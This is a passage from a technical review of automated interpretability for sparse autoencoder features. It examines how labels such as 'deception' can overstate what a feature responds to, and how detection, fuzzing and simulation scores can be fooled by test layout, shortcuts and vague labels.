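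Labels for a trained sparse autoencoder scored higher than labels for a randomly initialised one, and scores were higher in later layers, which are closer to the output. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that are hard to describe by their inputs were, on average, somewhat easier to describe by their effects.

Of the pipeline's scores, only this one bears on the effect reading, and for a word like "deception" it covers only part of that reading. A feature that made a model write "fraud" and "liar" would easily be labeled "deception", but a feature that made it tell a convincing lie might not be, because eight tokens of a convincing lie look like any other text. The score can support a claim about what the model writes about, but not a state reading.

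### "The words fake and false" or "intent to deceive"

Suppose a feature is active only on the words "fake" and "false". One explainer labels it "the words fake and false" and another "intent to deceive". A researcher runs a detection test with 10 activating texts, all about fraud, and 10 random inactive texts. Both labels fit every activating text and none of the inactive ones, so both score 1.0.

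The researcher then adds two more groups of texts. One has 10 activating texts with phrases such as "fake leather" and "a false ceiling". The other has 10 inactive texts that describe deceit without the words "fake" or "false", such as "she forged his signature and emptied the account".

| Group of 10 texts | Feature | Scorer given "the words fake and false" | Scorer given "intent to deceive" |
|---|---|---|---|
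| Fraud, with "fake" or "false" | active | accepts 10 | accepts 10 |
| Random | inactive | rejects 10 | rejects 10 |
| "Fake leather" and the like | active | accepts 10 | rejects 10 |
| Deceit, without either word | inactive | rejects 10 | accepts 10 |

The feature and labels are the same as before, but the texts are different. The lexical label still has a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate of 1, so its balanced accuracy stays at 1.0. The psychological label now has a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate of 10/20, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing.

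Either new group alone would have lowered the psychological label's score to 0.75, but the inactive texts are more dependable. A lenient scorer might accept "fake leather" as deceit because somebody could be trying to pass it off as real, and would be more likely to do so if the label were simply "deception". Only the inactive texts about deceit would then separate the labels.

Ordinary tests also favour broad labels, because they reveal that a label is too narrow more readily than that it is too broad. If the feature responded to deceit in general, any fair sample of its activating texts would include forgeries and lies described in other words, and the label "the words fake and false" would not cover them. As with simulation scores, random texts seldom reveal that a label is too broad. If a fraction p of inactive texts describe deceit, using the label "intent to deceive" lowers balanced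 accuracy by p/2 on average. With one such text in 200, the drop is 0.0025, which is far too small to notice. Using more random texts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the expected drop.

Fuzzing has much the same weakness. A mark on "invoices" or "the" is wrong under both labels, and a random mark will seldom land on a word like "swindled", where it would be wrong only under the lexical label. EleutherAI suggested a better way to make wrong examples, but left it for future work: replace the activating token with a synonym on which the feature is inactive. In the invented case, "fake invoices" would become "forged invoices", with "forged" marked. A scorer given the label "intent to deceive" would accept the mark, while one given "the words fake and false" would reject it.

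### Tests with similar negatives

Several researchers have tried to find inactive texts that are close to the activating ones. EleutherAI used "neighbours", features whose directions in the dictionary are similar to that of the feature under test. A text that activates a neighbour but not the feature under test should be a good counterexample. The first version of the method didn't properly account for texts that activate both features, and EleutherAI put the results in an appendix. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead searched for inactive sentences by their similarity to activating ones. They say existing labels are often too broad, and report that their closer inactive sentences expose biases in earlier labelling methods.

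Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, took 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder for each of eight models. They tested every label against two sets of inactive texts, one random and one of texts that activate a feature with a similar direction. Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, alternated as explainer and scorer. They measured AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random activating text above a random inactive one, where guessing gives 0.5.

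The average AUROC for standard sparse autoencoders was between 0.70 and 0.83 with random negatives, depending on the subject model and the explainer, and between 0.64 and 0.71 with similar negatives. It fell in all 16 comparisons, from 0.77 to 0.68 on average, so the labels lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. The explainer and scorer were different models here, so it is less likely that shared habits of association raised the scores.

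Some of that fall would have happened even with perfect labels, because a scorer makes more mistakes when the texts are similar. Still, the study shows that a score obtained with random negatives overstates how well a label separates its feature from similar ones. It doesn't sort labels by type, so it provides no evidence that scores fall more for psychological labels than for others.

Another approach is to test a feature on new texts that resemble the ones that activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* has a language model write such texts and checks whether the feature responds. Eight features responded to none of the new texts, even though their labels scored above 0.9. Three of them may have failed to respond because the new texts began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature. For the other five, the label, or the pattern that a reader sees in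 the examples, seems to be broader than what the feature responds to.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that a label can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. In a collection of 722 features labelled by hand, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The most common labels in the collection are mostly grammatical, so the rate for psychological labels could be quite different. McCann proposes scoring labels using pairs of similar features. The scorer sees one text that activates only the first feature and another that activates only the second, and chooses which better fits the first feature's label. If the label fits both features equally well, the expected score is 0.5. McCann has not run this test, and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as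 detection.

For the invented feature, a method based on neighbours would work only if the dictionary contained a nearby feature for other kinds of deceit. If the nearest neighbours responded to "fabric" and "leather", the similar negatives would be about upholstery, and a model using the label "intent to deceive" would correctly reject them all. Writing texts that fit only one of the two rival labels avoids this problem.

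## Audits of the scores themselves

A good score supports the wording of a label only if the score depends on that wording. In October 2026, Chen tested this by scoring simple rules that use only the layout of the test items and ignore the label and the text. On several public sets of items, these rules did better than the language models that had read the labels.

### Marks that reveal the answer

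Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 small. Each test used 25 short texts, 20 in which the feature was active and five in which it was inactive. Chen randomly selected 500 features from layer 8, which had 1,001 stored tests in total.

Neuronpedia cuts each active text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of them. The software marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, so it nearly always marks the centre. An inactive text has no peak, so the software picks positions to mark with a random number generator. It resets the generator to the same starting value each time, so it keeps marking the same positions, which almost never include the centre. A rule that accepts any text whose centre token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for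 the language models that read the labels.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version produced the tests. A wrong guess would affect only the positions in inactive texts, but the centre rule depends on those positions. If they were spread evenly at random, the rule's expected score would be 0.880, and it would beat the language models in only about half of the tests.

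A rule that uses only the number of marks avoids this problem. To decide how many tokens to mark in an inactive text, the software counts all the active tokens in a typical active text, including weakly active ones that it leaves unmarked in active texts. Inactive texts therefore have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active texts, and a rule based on this difference scores 0.969. The exact score of the centre rule is uncertain, but the marks clearly reveal most of the answers.

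EleutherAI's delphi software has similar faults. It always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in inactive texts, but only 4.3% of active texts have a mark there, so a rule based on whether that token is marked scores 0.978. Delphi also uses the same random seed to draw the explainer's texts and the test texts, so the two sets share 10 of the 50 active texts in each test.

None of this shows that the language models used the shortcuts. Chen looked for items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, and found only 16 for each of three scorers. In 11 of these the feature was active but the centre had no mark, and the scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. In the other five the feature was inactive but the centre had a mark, and all three scorers rejected them all. This suggests they were judging the marked words, although 16 items are very few. The scorers also tended to do better on features where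 counting marks worked better, so they may have partly used the count. Either way, a fuzzing score of 0.84 on these items is weak evidence for a label, because a rule that ignores the label can score 0.97.

### Predicting the excerpt without the token

OpenAI's data on GPT-2 XL neurons contains a different shortcut. For each neuron, the files list the five top-activating excerpts first. After seeing the data, Chen chose a rule that predicts an activation of 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every token in the rest. The rule's average score was 0.227, compared with GPT-4's 0.160, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule.

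The rule works because the simulation score pools the tokens from all the excerpts. Tokens in the top excerpts are more active on average, so a prediction that is merely higher for those excerpts correlates with the real activations, even if it gives no clue to which token activates the neuron. Chen separates the two kinds of success:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between predicted and real activations within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the predicted and real excerpt averages. The share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts is η², and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that is constant within each excerpt has η̂ = 1, so the first term disappears and the score is r_b η. The best possible prediction of this kind would score 0.288 on average across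 the 400 neurons.

This matters for psychological labels because a word like "deception" can fit a whole passage. If the top excerpts for the invented "false" neuron are all reports of fraud, a simulator given the label "deception" might predict the same moderate activity for every token in those reports and none elsewhere. It would score exactly as well as Chen's rule without identifying any token that activates the neuron. A researcher making a claim about what the neuron responds to would want to see the correlation within excerpts, which was 0.143 for GPT-4's predictions.

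### Scores without the shortcuts

Chen also built test items that remove the position cue, using 64-token windows of ordinary web text cut at random points so that the peak could fall anywhere. Each of 49 features had about five windows in which it was active and five random ones. The best single position for all the features now scored only 0.015.

The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. Most of the 0.331 came from predictions within windows, so Jev was identifying the right tokens as well as the right texts. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller scorer than those in most studies, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about where the features are active.

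But a shuffled label is easy to beat. If a feature responds to "fake" and "false", the labels "the words fake and false" and "intent to deceive" will both score higher than a label about baseball teams. The comparison shows that a label is better than an unrelated one, but not which of two related labels is right.

Another of Chen's tests compared different labels for the same feature. Neuronpedia had at least two labels for each of the 49 features, 105 in all, and Jev scored every label on both Neuronpedia's snippets and the new windows. The same label scored best on both sets of texts for 36 features, well above chance. But when Chen split each set in half, the best label differed between the halves for 25% of the features in one set and 31% in the other. With so few texts per feature, a slightly higher score for "deception" than for a plainer label would be very weak evidence that "deception"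 is the better label.

Chen's two rankings of features, one from Neuronpedia's snippets and one from the new windows, were similar, with a correlation of 0.73, so they did not show that the shortcuts had put features in the wrong order. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the new windows, but the windows also differed in length and composition. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) often obtained similar scores for trained networks and networks with random weights, so a high score does not even show that a feature reflects something the model learned in training.

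### How much a score moves

If scores are to help anyone choose between labels, they should also stay about the same when a researcher changes something that ought not to matter. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures this for features of two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 features in most conditions. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

- the source of the texts (a mixed collection called the Pile, cleaned web pages, Wikipedia or computer code)
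- the random draw of ten texts from a feature's 100 most strongly activating ones
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original or one of three paraphrases)

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features reflects differences in their scores that persist across conditions. The variance within features reflects how much one feature's score changes from one condition to the next. If three features score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one draw and exactly the same in the next, the ICC is 1. If the second draw gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 instead, the average is still 0.7, but the ranking is reversed and the estimated ICC falls below zero. The researchers count values under 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

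| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

In each cell, the first ICC is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. A low value for the source of texts is partly justified, because a feature might respond to one thing in Wikipedia and another in computer code. A low value for the random draw is harder to justify. One Pythia feature received the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of the five draws, with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

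The average simulation scores for the five draws ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus. The draws ranked in the same order on both models, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Something about each draw, perhaps how strongly its texts activated the features, probably raised or lowered all its scores together. This would not explain all of the instability, because the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

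Some of the low values may be specific to this study. Its simulation prompt produces one number per text, whereas OpenAI's simulator predicted every token, so each score probably depends on far fewer predictions. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so there was little signal to reproduce. The standard deviation of detection scores between features in the draws was around 0.05, which is also the smallest amount by which a score based on ten active and ten inactive texts can change. When features hardly differ, even small errors produce a low ICC. The algebra feature's detection score was 0.65 in all five draws.

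The high values for paraphrases are reassuring, since a score shouldn't depend on a choice between synonyms. But the prompt used to generate the paraphrases included the instruction "Keep the exact same meaning". The model might have rewritten "intent to deceive" as "the aim of misleading someone", but not as "the words fake and false", which has a different meaning and predicts different activations. The study therefore doesn't test how scores change when a lexical label replaces a psychological one. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made them look more interchangeable than they are, although paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar results for simulation and detection.

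One Apertus feature received three very different labels with similar simulation scores, depending on the source of the texts. Its label was "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" for the Pile (0.68) and "Attribution of statements, observations, or beliefs" for Wikipedia (0.82). For computer code, the label described assembly language (0.82). The Wikipedia label, which mentions beliefs, would suggest to a reader that the model keeps track of what people think. Each label was tested on texts from its own source, so the scores don't compare the labels directly. They do show that a label can score 0.82 when it describes only how a feature behaves in one kind of text.

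The researchers note that they measured whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct. A scorer that always accepted "deception" as a label for a feature that responds to the word "fake" would be perfectly consistent but wrong.

### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

A feature's effect on what the model writes is a separate check on its label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) compared labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini with both the activations and the steering effects of features in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from a public collection of sparse autoencoders.

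One feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it was active on both "coffee" and "coffin" because it responded to the token "coff". The researchers gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the". The model normally continued with "coffin into the grave", but when they strongly suppressed the feature, it continued with "casket into the ground". Suppressing "coff" should make the model use another word, so the steering result fits the activations. It contradicts the label because suppressing the idea of coffee should have no effect on a sentence about a funeral.

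The same pattern appeared with a feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, which was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Raising its activation made the model name Morocco as a country in North Africa, as the label suggests. But when the prompt was "My day starts", the model wrote about the morning and a "morning routine". A researcher who had tried only the first prompt would have thought the result confirmed the label.

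A detection test could catch the coffee error only if enough of the texts that activated the feature were about coffins. The explainer can recognise such patterns, since it labelled another feature, in layer 1, "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

Psychological labels could go wrong in the same way, but one that Ronge and colleagues tested did well. A feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" was active on words such as "regret", "grief" and "sorrow", which would also fit the plainer label "words for sorrow". But when the researchers increased the feature's activation, the model completed "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight", and went on to describe a rainy day in a place with no other people. A feature that only promoted words like "grief" would be unlikely to produce this. The result supports an effect reading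 of "sadness", in which the feature makes the model write sad stories, but it is not evidence that the model itself was sad.

In other cases the label seemed to fit the activations but did not predict the effect of raising the feature. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" was active on "Racing Pigeon". When the researchers raised it and asked the model to name a bird, it answered "American Robin" at all three strengths they tried. Raising a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at low strength, and to tennis only at twice that strength. Lowering a "deception" feature might likewise fail to make a model honest.

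The researchers picked these examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative count, so the study shows that labels can fail in this way but not how often they do. Each printed output is also a single continuation produced with a fixed random seed, and the model might sometimes have chosen "casket" anyway.

### Bad labels and bad features

A label can fail because the explainer missed a simple pattern, as it did with the coffee feature, or because the feature is polysemantic and may have no good short label. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) use four measures to try to tell these cases apart.

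Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough to produce new texts that activate the feature. A language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random natural texts:

clarity = |2P − 1|

P is the chance that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. If the label is useless, P is 0.5 and clarity is 0.

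The next two measures, responsiveness and purity, use natural texts that a language model has rated by whether the concept in the label is absent, partly expressed or clearly expressed. Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity to compare activations on texts that clearly express the concept with activations on those that do not. Purity measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that express the concept, and it falls if unrelated texts activate the feature just as strongly.

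The fourth measure, faithfulness, tests the effect reading. The researchers have the subject model continue random texts with the feature at various strengths, and a language model judges how many of the continuations express the concept:

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share with the feature switched off, and R_max is the largest share at any strength. If 10% of continuations mention deception with the feature off and 40% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. The formula uses the best setting, so it does not measure the feature's normal effect.

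Puri and colleagues show how these measures separate the two kinds of failure. One feature responded to the idiom "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activated the feature did contain the word. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts seldom uses the idiom. The feature had a clear pattern, but its label needed changing. Another feature's label captured its main concept, but purity was low because the feature also responded strongly to other things, so rewording the label for that concept would not have helped.

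If the invented feature for "fake" and "false" were labelled "intent to deceive", a model given that label might write ten texts about forgers, liars and swindlers, four of which happened to contain "fake" or "false". The feature would be active on those four and inactive on the other six and on the random texts. If ties count as half, P is 0.7 and clarity is 0.4. The label "the words fake and false" would have a clarity of 1. But if the model often used the word "fake" in stories about fraud, the psychological label would also score well, so the result depends partly on which words the model tends to use when it writes the texts.

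Purity might not reveal the problem either. It would fall if the feature were strongly active on "fake leather" and the rating model marked deceit as absent. But a lenient model might rate deceit as partly expressed, and FADE discards all texts with that rating as ambiguous. These texts are often the ones that could distinguish "deception" from a plainer label. Ratings from different models also agree least on them. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, matched the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, but on only 45% of those that GPT-4o rated as partly expressing it.

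FADE shows that a label with a high simulation score can still have faults. Puri and colleagues took existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and compared the top tenth by simulation score with the whole sample. The top tenth scored only slightly higher on clarity and responsiveness, and lower on purity. The explainer that wrote those labels was trained on labels that did well in simulation, so it may have learned to write descriptions that help a simulator without ruling out the other texts on which a neuron is active.

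## One deception feature, several labels: what shapes an explainer's choice of words

GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled a layer 8 feature of GPT-2 small "words indicating deception or distortion of information". Neuronpedia also has a label from GPT-4o mini for the same feature, "terms related to deception and misleading information". Both models used OpenAI's prompt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods.

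Without a direct count of explainers' word choices, there is only indirect evidence, and it doesn't show a special preference for psychological words. It better supports a general tendency for explainers to sometimes replace a word or grammatical pattern with a broader theme. If the word is "false" or "afraid", the theme will often be psychological. Prompts and the choice of evidence can make such labels more likely, and readers who search thousands of labels for a striking word will tend to find them.

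### "Words indicating" and "references to"

Each of the two labels combines "deception" with a plainer phrase that could also cover honest mistakes. The tokens the feature most promotes fit the plainer phrases better than "deception". Besides "inaccurate" and "assumptions", they include "statements", "factual", "portrayal" and "impression", and none of the top ten is a word like "lie" or "fraud". Several would naturally follow an adjective such as "false" or "misleading", as in "false assumptions" or "a misleading impression", so the feature may be active on such adjectives. In that case, "words for inaccuracy" would be at least as good a label. The promoted tokens can't settle this, because they show what the feature makes more likely, not where it is active.

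The explainers' prompts probably showed very little of what the feature does. The feature is active on about 3,100 of the 3.1 million tokens that Neuronpedia ran (0.099%), and OpenAI's original version of the prompt contained only five excerpts.

Read literally, both labels describe vocabulary, so they support only a topic reading. So does "references to dishonesty and deception in various contexts", which GPT-4o mini wrote for a feature in layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia lists the tokens this feature promotes. The first is "/false", and most of the rest are fragments such as "inth", "akens" and "ushima". They give no reason to think that the feature makes Llama deceive anyone, or even write about deception.

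Other labels have no such qualifier. According to Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled a feature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct "Anthropomorphism". This could mean that the text discusses anthropomorphism, that it treats a machine as a person, or that the assistant is describing itself as a person. The last possibility matters in research on models' claims to be conscious. "References to anthropomorphism" would have suggested the first meaning.

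### Instructions and sample labels

Qualifiers sometimes disappear because the prompt forbids them. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) labelled features of Qwen3-30B-A3B with a prompt that bans labels of the form "xxx words", "xxx tokens" or "xxx-related". The ban is meant to produce specific labels, such as "European capitals" instead of "locations". But the prompt also recommends "negation / denial" over "negative words", which replaces a kind of word with something a person does. An explainer following these rules would probably shorten "terms related to deception" to "deception", and readers could no longer tell that the label was about vocabulary.

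The same prompt describes what to expect at each depth of the network. For early layers, it mentions particular words, local grammar and formatting. For middle layers, it mentions "reasoning states" and "intent", with sample labels that include "step-by-step reasoning" and "uncertainty expression". If a middle-layer feature responds to "perhaps" and "maybe", either a list of those words or "uncertainty expression" would fit as a label, but only the second matches a sample. The prompt presents depth as a tiebreaker that clear evidence should override, so depth would matter most in close cases like this. The labels are also poor evidence that middle layers contain more abstract features than early layers do, because the prompt supplied that expectation.

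Such prompts may have little effect on the final labels. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *SAE Interprets MoE* also gives a short label to each expert in layer 30, one of the middle layers. Most of these labels describe subjects or formats, such as "chemistry terminology and notation". A few mention reasoning, such as "conditional reasoning and self-correction", and mentions of emotions and motives are rare. However, each expert handles many features, so its label could easily omit psychological words that appear in the labels for individual features.

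Other prompts encourage the explainer more mildly to look beyond the word. The one in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* asks what "concept or pattern" a feature detects and requires the answer to start with the concept. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) marks the active tokens but instructs the explainer to consider the context before them too. The instruction is sensible because a feature's activation can depend on earlier tokens, but it also gives the explainer a reason to base its label on a fraud described in the previous sentence when the feature responds only to the marked word "fake". The prompt includes ten texts on which the feature is inactive, but these would correct that mistake only if some of them described deceit without using the word.

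Lee and colleagues tried several simpler prompts in 2023. The most successful one raised the average simulation score of GPT-3.5's labels from 0.172 to 0.212 but left GPT-4's at about 0.174. Five of the researchers also rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-3.5's average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3, while GPT-4's was 4.4 with either prompt.

This experiment tested the layout of the prompt. Lee and colleagues kept OpenAI's worked examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether those examples influence an explainer's vocabulary. To test that, researchers could have an explainer label the same features twice from the same texts, once with sample answers like "uncertainty expression" and once with sample answers like "the words 'perhaps' and 'maybe'". This test would be cheap to run, but no one seems to have published one.

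### Activating texts and promoted tokens

The evidence given to an explainer can determine whether its label describes a word or a topic. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* compares two ways of labelling the same features. For one feature, the method that used activating texts gave a label about parts of the word "Redbubble" (an online marketplace) and common function words. The method that used another model's verbal descriptions of the activations labelled it "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". Both methods scored close to chance overall, so the scores don't indicate which label is better.

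*SAE Interprets MoE* shows the explainer five randomly chosen activating texts along with the five strongest. According to the paper, the strongest texts are often very similar, which biases the explainer towards their "literal surface pattern". For the "buffer" feature that Paulo and colleagues describe, a wider sample instead drew attention to spelling. A wider sample can therefore make a label more abstract or more literal, depending on the feature.

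Labels based on promoted tokens look quite different. The explainer in *SAE Interprets MoE* also receives the ten tokens that a feature's direction most promotes and the ten it most suppresses, and it puts "Say" or "Don't Say" in front of labels that are mainly about output. For the GPT-2 feature, this could produce something like "Say inaccurate". Readers are unlikely to mistake that label for evidence that GPT-2 was being deceptive. It is a claim about the feature's effect, but only its direct effect on the next token, because the token lists leave out anything that later layers do with the feature.

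Researchers can label some features without an explainer. *Circuit Insights* introduces WeightLens, a method for transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. WeightLens uses the model's weights to find tokens that ought to activate a feature, then runs the model to check that they do. It merges forms of the same word and uses the resulting list as the label, sometimes adding tokens the feature promotes. For a hypothetical feature that is active only on "fake" and "false", the label would be those two words. On features that don't depend on context, these labels did at least as well as explainers' labels. WeightLens can't label features that do depend on context, which would almost certainly include a feature that responded to lying in general.

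### From words to themes

Explainers sometimes describe what a word means when naming the word would be enough. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature of Google's Gemma 3 whose strongest activations are consistently on "forever". Its Neuronpedia label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Another feature, most active on "lively", is labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres". Neither label is psychological, but describing "false" in the same way would produce "deception".

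A third label in the same comparison, "Gu followed by letters or syllables", describes spelling. Its feature is active on words such as "guarana" and "gucci". Meng and colleagues use a different method, in which they add a feature's direction to a model's internal activations and train the model to describe it. This method labeled the first feature "forever". They selected these cases to show how their method differs, so the cases don't show how often explainers name a theme instead of a word. The new method may also do this, since its training data consists of Neuronpedia labels.

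In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Grindrod (2026) discusses an automated label that seems to describe a theme instead of a grammatical pattern. The feature comes from the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, and it is active on "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* line about "growing grim about the mouth". Its automated label is about "physical actions and states involving force or effort", and its strongest activations include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared". Grindrod suggests that the feature really responds to verbs that take a body part as an argument, such as the subject or object. This would explain why it is active in the *Moby-Dick* phrase, which mentions a mouth but involves no effort. A person had labelled the same feature "Physical/human-body-related verbs", which is much closer to Grindrod's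 interpretation.

Effort is only marginally psychological, and the other labels for "growing" don't follow the same pattern. The explainer described one feature as responding mainly to "grow" and its inflections, and another to verbs ending in "-ing". Grindrod chose the example because very few features were active on the word, which made it easy to inspect. The example shows that an explainer can miss a grammatical pattern, but it is a single case.

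McCann argues that automated labels tend instead towards broad noun phrases and grammatical categories. The data are the 722 hand-labelled features, which share only 235 different labels, averaging about three words each. The ten most common labels cover 38.9% of the features, and none of the fifteen most common is psychological. Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits, about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

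Detection scoring doesn't discourage vague labels, because a score depends only on the label and on which test texts activate the feature. Two features with the same label that are active on exactly the same test texts must therefore receive the same score. For example, one feature might respond to the word "false" and another to lying in general, but if both are active on the same test texts, "deception" scores equally well for both. McCann concludes that explainers under pressure to score well will tend to write generic labels that fit a whole group of similar features.

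This is weak evidence against a special preference for psychology. Experts wrote the 722 labels by hand, so McCann has only predicted the drift of automated pipelines, not measured it. Labels such as "promotes singular verbs" suggest that the original research was largely about grammatical agreement, which would by itself fill the collection with grammatical labels. Most explainers write a label once, with no training on the scores, so it is unclear how the pressure would affect them. Even if the prediction is right, "deception" is itself a broad noun phrase, so a pipeline that favoured generic labels could produce too many psychological ones without favouring psychology as such.

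### What experts found wrong with the labels

If explainers tend to overlook the form of words, people who check their labels should find more errors about form than about meaning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability researchers to check labels for features of Gemma 2 9B. The model's sparse autoencoder had 16,384 features in the chosen layer, and each had a label from Llama 3.1 70B, one from GPT-4o mini and one from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The experts did not rewrite any labels. When the labels for a feature were inadequate, they recorded what kind of failure it was:

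- "Missed Syntax" if the labels left out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix
- "Missed Context" if they left out a shared topic, domain or tone
- "Noisy Activation" if the feature had no coherent pattern to describe

Across the three sessions, the experts recorded Missed Syntax 13 times by hand and Missed Context 7 times. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, later classified all 233 features that the experts had fully diagnosed by hand, and found 16 cases of Missed Syntax and 11 of Missed Context. Both differences fit a preference for themes, but they are small and could easily be due to chance. Software extended each expert's judgements to the remaining features, with inconsistent results. It produced 70 cases of Missed Syntax and 731 of Missed Context for the first expert, and 1,187 of Missed Syntax and 243 of Missed Context for the second. Noisy Activation was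 far more common than either, at over 7,000 features for each expert.

The hand counts may understate errors about form. One expert said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones, so people who check labels may miss the same patterns that explainers miss. The labels also influenced the experts. One expert, who could find no pattern in a feature's texts, borrowed the explainers' phrase "careful examination of records", which names a mental act. The expert rejected it only after rereading the texts and finding several mismatches. Another expert usually read the explainers' phrases first and later reversed three verdicts, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring on those phrases. They recommend looking at the activating texts before reading any label.

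Kim and colleagues also write that explainers have "different priors and linguistic biases" and often contradict one another. They did not measure these biases, and their labels would not be ideal for measuring them. They took the GPT and Gemini labels from Neuronpedia and generated the Llama labels themselves from a different selection of texts. If one set contained more words like "intent", the reason could be the explainer or the texts it was given.

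### Searching for a striking word

Researchers often start from a word and look for features whose labels contain it. Meng and colleagues point out that searching for features by concept depends on people's hypotheses about which concepts to look for. Someone worried about dishonest models will search for "deception" and probably not for "adjectives before 'impression'". In a large dictionary, such a search can return mostly bad labels even if explainers seldom make mistakes and are not biased toward psychological words.

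Suppose a dictionary has one million features, 200 of which respond to deceit in general. The explainer labels 90% of these "deception" and mistakenly gives the same label to one in 2,000 of the others. A search for that label returns 180 correct results and about 500 wrong ones, so about 26% are right. A researcher who then picks the result with the most alarming examples may do worse, because strong examples make a broad label look convincing.

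Several features can also share a label. McCann therefore recommends reading a claim that a model uses the feature with a given label as a claim that it uses one of the features with that label. A search for "deception" might return one feature active on "false", another active in reports of fraud and a third active in fiction about spies. Finding that one of them affects a model's answers would not show that the other two do.

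### Counts, and the comparison that is missing

The closest thing to a count of psychological labels comes from neuroscience. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which features of a language model best predict activity in people's brains. GPT-4 described each feature from its 20 most strongly activating tokens, with a few words of context, and sorted it into a category. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, 55% of features were lexical and 8% were semantic. In layer 24, 41% were semantic, 22% syntactic and 11% lexical.

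In Llama 3.1 8B, at the layer that best predicted brain activity, the researchers classed 18% of semantic features as being about emotion and 11% as being about social or mental matters. If about two-fifths of all features in that layer were semantic, as in layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, these two groups would make up roughly 12% of all features. These figures count features by subject matter, and the "social or mental" group includes features that have nothing to do with mental states. The figures also don't show whether a plainer label would have fitted. For example, one feature is active on the verbs in "she believed that he", "they wanted to help" and "he thought about her". The human verdict was that it clearly responds to mental states, but on the printed examples it could equally respond to past-tense verbs that follow a pronoun.

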